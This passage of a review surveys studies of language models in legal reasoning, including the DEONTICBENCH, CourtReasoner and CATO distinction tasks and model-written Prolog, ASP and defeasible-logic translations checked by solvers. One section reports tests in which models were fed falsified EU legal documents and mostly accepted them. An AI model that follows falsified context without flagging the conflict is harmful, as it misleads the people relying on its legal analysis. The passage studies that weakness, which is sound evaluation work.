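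In the third task, models identify whether courts changed their decisions because of new legislation, a reversed precedent, new social norms or new facts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 per cent at low effort and GPT-5 scored 55 per cent. Gemini chose social norms too often, and GPT-5 new facts. The distinction matters for finding the law because the reversal of a precedent binds later courts, while a change in social norms by itself does not.

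Molfetta and colleagues studied relations between European Union laws, such as one law repealing another or extending its validity. They tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about the legal effect of these relations. The models answered from memory, then with the two relevant documents, and then with falsified versions of the documents. The falsified versions changed details such as dates, scope or which law ranks higher, and the prompt allowed models to disregard misleading text.

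| Model | From memory | True documents | Falsified documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% |

When given true documents, the best models usually identified the effect of a repeal or an extension correctly. On implicit repeals, where one law displaces another without expressly repealing it, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99 per cent of the time with true documents, but 5 per cent of the time when the same questions came with falsified ones.

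Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled. The table mostly fits this, but a simpler explanation is that models that are better at reading follow whatever text they get. A model that sees only a falsified date can check it only against its memory, which was often wrong too. If it accepts the date, it is mistaken about the source, but its inference from that source may be flawless. Still, a lawyer who remembered a different date would look it up, so a model should at least mention the conflict.

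Molfetta and colleagues also argue that law is more vulnerable to this than medicine, where facts are more stable. Their results support the claim for only some models. With falsified medical texts, GPT-OSS 120B still got 55 per cent right, but four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models also base their analysis on a client's unchecked account and then build legal support for it. If John says that his addiction is chronic, a model might write a sound argument from D4 without asking for medical evidence. The argument's quality would make any factual error harder to notice.

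### Distinguishing a precedent

With precedents, one can isolate inference by giving the model a list of factors. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, did this with the trade-secret factors and hierarchy of the CATO program. A model receives a precedent and a new case, each with four factors, and has to do one of three tasks:

1. List every distinction, meaning every difference that makes the precedent a weaker match for the new case.
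2. Decide whether one given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed.
3. List every significant distinction, meaning one that can be emphasised and cannot be downplayed.

For example, if the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery instead, the difference is not significant, because both suggest improper means. If nothing in the new case suggested improper means, the defendant could emphasise the difference. The hierarchy also marks some support as weak, and a factor on the other side with strong support for the same general concern can block it.

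| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reasoning model on each task | 100% | 92% (GPT-5) | 34% (Qwen3 235B) |
| Worst reasoning model on each task | 100% | 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Qwen3 235B without extended thinking | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Task 3 counts an answer as correct only if the whole list is right, which lowers scores but doesn't explain all of the drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one with 92 per cent accuracy, independently of the others, it would get all eight right about 52 per cent of the time, but no model got more than 34 per cent of the lists right. Unless the distinctions in Task 3 were harder, the models must have had trouble combining judgments they could make one at a time.

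In one example, GPT-OSS 120B treated a factor in the new case as significant because it found nothing comparable in the precedent. It had missed a factor in the precedent that supported the same general issue. The model had all the facts and rules it needed, so this was an error of inference.

Models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On Task 2, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of words) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive reasoning, but hard problems would produce the same pattern because they take longer and cause more mistakes. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 is better evidence about the effect of reasoning. Extended thinking raised accuracy on Task 2 from 30 to 79 per cent.

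### Arguing like a court

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems from 2024 and 2025 by giving them the facts and a legal question from American court opinions and asking them to write the court's reasoning. The systems could search for precedents online. Experienced lawyers and paralegals then checked whether each citation was relevant, whether the system had correctly stated the conditions of the cited rule, and whether the argument showed that the facts met them.

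More than 60 per cent of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53 per cent contained irrelevant citations. An irrelevant citation is an error in finding the law, and a missing condition is an error in reading or interpreting it. An invalid argument is closer to an error in inference, though the category is less clear-cut. The reviewers agreed least often about whether arguments were valid.

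The table shows average scores, from 0 to 4, for GPT-4o with its "Deep Research" tool.

| What the system had to do | Citations | Conditions | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the side that won | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Same, without the most important fact | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Same, without the least important fact | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Argue for the side that lost | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

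Han and colleagues removed facts to test whether a system understood why the court had decided as it did. If so, losing the most important fact should force it to find a new argument, while losing a trivial one should change little. But the argument scores fell by almost the same amount either way. This may be because, whenever they removed a fact, they also told the system not to copy the court's method, and that instruction alone could have lowered the scores.

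The low scores for the losing side suggest that these systems were better at supporting a known result than at arguing a case. The scores may also be low because the losing side's legal positions were weaker, since a court had already rejected them. A lawyer for that side would still need good arguments, because whenever a court distinguishes a precedent, someone has argued that it should apply.

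### Finding the factors in past cases

Another approach uses the language model for reading and a program for inference. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, including PROLEG's creator Satoh, tested it on invented credit card applications in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025).

The program treats past cases as arguments in a graph. A case defeats a less specific case with the opposite outcome, meaning one whose factors are only some of its own. A past case is relevant only if the new case has all its factors. Suppose the bank approves applications by default:

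- In Case 1, the applicant had a limited credit history, and the bank refused. This defeats the default.
- In Case 2, the applicant had a limited credit history and a low income but a long, stable employment history, and the bank approved. This defeats Case 1.
- The new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank, but not the other factors in Case 2. The new case therefore defeats Case 2 as irrelevant.

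This is a chain of four arguments, like the fourth row of John's case. Case 2 is defeated, which reinstates Case 1. Case 1 then defeats the default, so the bank refuses the application.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use a language model to process the description of each past case, rather than listing its factors beforehand. The model determines whether the case is relevant to the new one and which of the new applicant's factors it contains. The program then builds the graph and calculates the grounded extension.

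The combined method did better than giving a model all the cases in a single prompt and asking for the outcome, but only when the new case had many factors. With few factors, the single prompt did better, perhaps because the inference was easy and the combined method required more separate readings, any of which could be wrong. A language model had written the short case descriptions to match lists of factors, so real judgments would probably be harder to read.

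An exact calculation can't correct a misreading. If the model wrongly classifies the new applicant as having a long, stable employment history and a low income, Case 2 becomes relevant and defeats Case 1. The default then stands, and the program approves an application it should have refused.

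## Letting a model write the rules and a solver apply them

Solvers apply exceptions exactly, but someone first has to write the law in a solver's notation, which is slow even for experienced coders. Language models write much faster, so many researchers have a model translate the law and the facts and then use a solver for the inference. This prevents errors of inference, but a mistake in the translation can still reverse the verdict.

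### John's case with one priority missing

For the fourth row of John's case, the method works like this:

1. The model reads D1 to D4 and an account of what happened.
2. It writes the facts in the solver's notation: John culpably damaged the car, he lacked capacity, this was his own fault, and it came from a chronic addiction.
3. It writes the rules and ranks the ones that conflict.
4. The solver works out what follows.
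5. If the solver reports an error, such as a missing bracket, the model corrects the program and the solver runs it again.

In defeasible logic, a good translation would contain the rules E0 to E4 used earlier, with the rankings E2 > E1, E3 > E0 and E4 > E3. From these, the solver concludes that John is not liable. Now suppose the model leaves out E4 > E3, which is an easy mistake because nothing in the wording of D4 mentions D3. The solver then reasons as follows:

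1. John's own fault triggers E3, which removes the excuse, and his chronic condition triggers E4, which restores it. Neither rule outranks the other, so the solver cannot prove that the excuse applies.
2. E2, the rule that would clear John, needs that proof, so the solver discards it.
3. Nothing else opposes E1, the rule that makes people liable for culpable damage, so John is liable.

Each step is correct and the program is well formed, so there is no error message to send back. The reader sees a firm verdict that looks just like a correct one. In ASPIC+, the same omission would leave all four arguments undecided under the grounded extension, and the missing verdict would at least be a warning.

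A simple check could catch this mistake by listing every pair of rules with opposite conclusions and no ranking. It would not catch a reversed ranking, which would also make John liable.

### Direct answers against Prolog programs

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, published in April, compared this method with direct answers on 6,232 tasks from four domains:

- US federal tax: 100 tasks ask how much tax a person owes, and 276 ask whether a claim about the tax follows from the statute.
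- Airline baggage: 300 tasks ask for the total fee under an airline's policy.
- State housing law: 5,314 tasks are yes-or-no questions about housing statutes.
- Immigration: 242 tasks ask whether an appeals office accepted or dismissed an appeal.

The model receives the relevant rules in all three setups. In the first, it answers directly. In the second, it writes a Prolog program containing the rules and the facts, and a solver runs the program. The third is the same as the second, except that the model first sees examples of such programs.

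The main results come from hard subsets of 28 to 80 questions each. Scores for tax sums and baggage fees are the percentage of answers correct to within a dollar. The other scores are macro-F1, on which random guessing would get about 50 if both answers were equally common.

| Hard questions | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, Prolog | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples | Best of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
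| Tax sums | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 44.4 (o3, Prolog) |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 90.8 (o3, Prolog with examples) |
| Tax claims | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct) |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1, direct) |
| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 46.8 (GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples) |

Dou and colleagues report best results of 44.4 per cent on tax sums and 46.6 per cent on housing law. Their full results include slightly higher scores of 46.8 per cent on housing law and 45.8 per cent on tax sums, the latter from GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model they tested separately. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve results on the tax sums.

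Writing a Prolog program helped GPT-5.1 with sums, fees and housing law, but made it worse at tax claims and immigration appeals. The way the researchers chose the hard questions may partly explain the worse results. They had three models write Prolog for every task, marked a task as potentially hard if at least one program failed, and then reviewed these tasks by hand. They didn't select tasks on which direct answers failed, so the comparison is biased against Prolog, which makes its lead on the other three kinds of question more impressive.

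On questions about baggage fees, o3 scored 37.8 per cent when it answered directly, 18.5 when it wrote a program without examples and 90.8 when it wrote one after seeing examples. Every baggage question uses the same policy, so an example program already translates much of that policy into code. The high score may therefore show how well o3 adapts a translation that people have checked, rather than how well it writes a new one.

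On housing law, even the best score is roughly what a coin flip would get. GPT-5.1's direct answers scored much lower, which is unlikely to result from guessing. The model must have misread many of these questions in a consistent way, unless the human review missed some errors in the answer key.

Dou and colleagues also looked at hard questions on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. On housing law, more than 93 per cent of the errors came from using the wrong rule. On tax sums, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status. On baggage fees, the models wrote wrong calculations or thresholds into their programs, which accounted for all the errors when they had seen examples and 75 per cent when they had not. The solver couldn't correct any of these errors because it ran the program exactly as written.

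The scoring counted programs that did not run as wrong answers. Prolog programs failed to run more often, while direct answering gave more wrong answers. An office that decides real applications would much prefer a crash to a wrong answer, since a person can take over when a program crashes. The scores therefore somewhat understate Prolog's value, although many of the failed programs ran and gave a wrong answer.

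### What training changed

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, in three stages. It first learned to imitate reference programs through supervised training. It then learned to prefer a reference program to one the untrained model had written. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a solver ran the model's programs, and the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer.

The table gives the scores for writing Prolog with examples.

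| Hard questions | Before training | After the supervised stage | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sums | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Baggage fees | 15.9 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| Tax claims | 29.1 | 41.6 | 54.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 35.0 | 46.4 |
| Housing law | 35.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The later stages helped with tax claims and immigration appeals but did little for housing law, and every version of the model got fewer than 10 per cent of the tax sums right. Without examples, the fully trained model got none of the baggage fees right, so it still needed a translation to adapt. Training on programs also improved some direct answers, with the score on immigration appeals rising from 36.1 to 55.8 after the supervised stage.

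A program that didn't run could earn a reward of up to 0.2 if it used the same terms as the reference program, while one that ran and gave a wrong answer earned nothing. This partial reward was meant to help the model early in training, but it also trained the model to favor visible failures over wrong verdicts, which is sensible for legal work.

### Turning a telephone code into defeasible rules

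Prolog programs express priorities between rules only indirectly, through the rules' conditions. Horner and colleagues instead had models translate law into defeasible deontic logic, which lets one rank rules directly. They used three paragraphs on complaints from the Australian telephone code, which forbids companies to close a complaint without the customer's consent. They split the paragraphs into short passages and gave these to eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

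They first judged whether the rules covered everything in the passage. If not, the passage lost half its score. They then asked five questions about each rule, in order:

1. Is it valid in the logic's notation?
2. Does it mean what the passage means?
3. Does it correctly distinguish duties, prohibitions and permissions?
4. Does it have the right conditions?
5. Are its terms clear, and the same as in other rules where they should be?

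A rule that failed one question automatically failed the later ones.

In a separate comparison with 52 rules written by experts, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on other passages gave one of the best results. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. The models never confused duties, prohibitions and permissions in this comparison. Some of the rules marked wrong were reasonable. For example, the code requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer asks for urgent treatment. The experts had left this requirement out, so models lost points for including it.

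One model mistranslated a rule by writing that a company must not close a complaint if the customer has not consented and the company has not complied with any of three other clauses. Horner and colleagues object that these conditions are unnecessary, because the exceptions already have their own rules. In this logic, the conditions also make the prohibition apply only if somebody proves that the customer did not consent. If the file doesn't record whether the customer consented, the company no longer has a duty to keep the complaint open. John's case had the same problem when we rewrote D1 with its exceptions inside it.

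Cross-references also caused trouble. For the clauses that allow a company to close a complaint, models invented conditions such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with" that no other rule established, so the permission could never apply. Models also used different names for the same fact in different passages, such as "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days", which a solver treats as unrelated.

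The study left out priorities because the text contained few conflicts that needed them. So it doesn't test whether models can supply priorities, whose absence from the translation made John liable.

It is also unclear what score should count as perfect. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act and agreed on the meaning of about 3 per cent of the rules. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 per cent. The model's 36 matches out of 52 look quite good beside that, although the two studies used different laws and different ways of counting.

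### Sending the errors back

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested how much models gain from correcting their programs. Answer set programming (ASP) resembles Prolog and also uses negation as failure. A program can have several answer sets, which are alternative sets of conclusions, like the extensions of default logic.

The solver runs the model's program and returns either answers or an error message. The model then decides whether to accept the result or revise the program. The model receives a short guide to the language but no worked examples or task-specific instructions.

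Two of the tests, from Xiu and Liu's *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, check whether a model can determine if a conclusion holds in every extension or in at least one. The table shows average accuracy for five models from 2024 and 2025.

| Test | Direct answer | First program | Program after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in every extension | 59.0% | 80.7% | 90.5% |
| Holds in at least one extension | 52.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
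| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| All tests, including puzzles and planning | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% |

On the tests of defeasible reasoning, the solver helped most when a question required comparing several extensions, which is tedious to do in prose. Its largest gains on any test came on the hardest puzzles, such as a set of unusual sudokus, where accuracy rose from 8.4 to 59.8 per cent. It brought no overall gain on BoardgameQA, where the question states which rule outranks which. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection that includes BoardgameQA questions, found that leading models often answered "unknown" because they had failed to find a proof that existed. A solver finds every proof its program allows, which should have helped on BoardgameQA, but errors in translating the questions into programs probably cancelled out this advantage.

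The choice of solver matters as well. Ishay and Lee compared ASP with a solver for monotonic logic, giving the models no guide to either language. Accuracy on the "every extension" questions was 92.9 per cent with ASP and 35.8 per cent with the monotonic solver, while guessing would give about 33 per cent. The monotonic solver returned "unknown" for 94.5 per cent of these questions. The strict version of John's rules failed in the same way, because nothing follows from it until someone has ruled out the exception.

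Revision mainly fixed mistakes in form. For four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles, it changed the number of faulty final programs as follows:

| Fault | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Ran too long | 17 | 9 |
| Gave a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |
| Gave no answer | 116 | 104 |

Some programs that gave wrong answers after revision had probably failed to compile before it, so revision may have fixed more mistakes in meaning than these totals suggest. Still, error messages can help locate syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, but they don't show when a rule lacks an exception.

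The model also has to recognise when its program is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 5 per cent of the cases where it accepted a result, and DeepSeek V3 in 37 per cent. In John's case, the model would have to recognise that "liable" is the wrong verdict before it looked for the missing priority. To do that, it would have to work through the exceptions itself, which the solver was supposed to do.

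### When the model has the last word

Some systems use a solver but let the model give the final answer. In *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model selects the relevant rules, outlines how they relate to the facts, and translates this outline into ErgoAI, a logic language in which exceptions can override rules. A script repairs simple mistakes and discards anything that still doesn't compile. The model then receives the outline, the remaining program and the solver's answers before giving the final answer.

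Discarding faulty rules is risky. If E2 fails to compile, the remaining program makes John liable whether or not he has an excuse. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that important information could be lost, so they give the model the outline as well as the solver's answers, and it may still recover the excuse from the outline.

The method beat the best of four ordinary prompts for most of the six models. On questions about US tax law, accuracy rose from 65.1 to 72.4 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 65.5 to 72.4 for DeepSeek R1, but fell from 72.4 to 69.7 for o3-mini. On contracts, Mistral gained about eight points while DeepSeek R1 hardly changed. For contract questions about exceptions, accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with the best ordinary prompt, so the average gain doesn't show that the models got better at handling contract exceptions.

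LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang, Li and colleagues published in 2025, uses a solver only to resolve conflicts between rules. According to Han and colleagues, it extracts the preferences between rules, calculates the grounded extension and uses this to guide the model's final answer. In John's case, the model would be given the result that B and G stand. It should then answer "not liable", but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

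In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared several systems of this general kind. They divided the work into four stages: building the arguments, estimating their strength or priority, calculating the result, and making the decision. Their tests used debates and factual claims rather than statutes, although in one debate test the systems had to say which side had won in the US Supreme Court.

On the debates, a model that answered directly was right 74.4 per cent of the time. ArgLLM, which generates arguments for and against a claim and calculates the claim's strength from the strengths of those arguments, reached at most 65.7 per cent. A new method by Han and colleagues built arguments from the perspectives of the actual debaters and reached 78.4 per cent. A language model asked to judge from the same arguments and strengths scored 75.1 per cent, so the exact calculation seems to have helped.

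But the calculation started from another model's direct estimate, which was already right 77.0 per cent of the time, and improved on it by only 1.4 percentage points. When the estimate's confidence was at least 80 per cent, the calculation corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. In the Supreme Court cases, a majority vote among five direct answers scored 83.6 per cent, against 81.0 for the new method.

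For factual claims, they used the grounded extension to decide which evidence to accept. One question was whether a spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline suggested that it had, but the article said that vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The system rated the article's text as more credible than its headline, so the text defeated the headline, and the model correctly answered "no".

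Most questions contained no conflict that the system could resolve this way. With ten pieces of evidence, the grounded extension included all ten in 73 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the test. Resolving conflicts can't help much when they are rare or the system fails to find them. On one test, telling the model which evidence stood, without the credibility ratings, lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 76.7 per cent, while supplying both raised it to 80.3 per cent.

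### What the solver guarantees

A correct solver guarantees that the verdict follows from the written rules, facts and priorities. The verdict stays the same as long as they do, whereas a language model may later give a different answer. The solver can also list the rules behind a verdict, so John's lawyer could see that a priority is missing and challenge the omission. *Argumentative Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people have no comparably reliable way to correct a step in a model's own reasoning, because a new prompt may not have the intended effect.

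The solver does not guarantee that the rules match the law, that the facts match the evidence, or that the chosen logic treats ties as a court would. Solvers therefore seem most useful when the rules are clear but there are many steps, sums or possible extensions. Direct answers did better on immigration appeals, where much of the work is judging whether the facts meet a legal standard. A formal rule can state the standard, but a person or a model still has to make that judgment.

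The guarantee is also weaker if the model translates the law again for every case, as in the tests by Dou and colleagues. They chose this design partly because it confines each mistake to one case and adapts easily when the law changes. But two people with identical facts could then get different verdicts because the model translated the statute differently for each. An office could avoid this by having lawyers check one translation and then using it for every case, with the model supplying only the facts. De Angelis (2025) proposes a similar split, in which a neural network extracts the facts from a description of the case and another program learns the rules from examples.

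Lawyers should check a translation by reading it and by running it on cases whose outcomes they already know, including cases where an exception has its own exception. Without the ranking of E4 over E3, the program still gives the right verdict in the first three rows of John's case and gives the wrong one only in the fourth.
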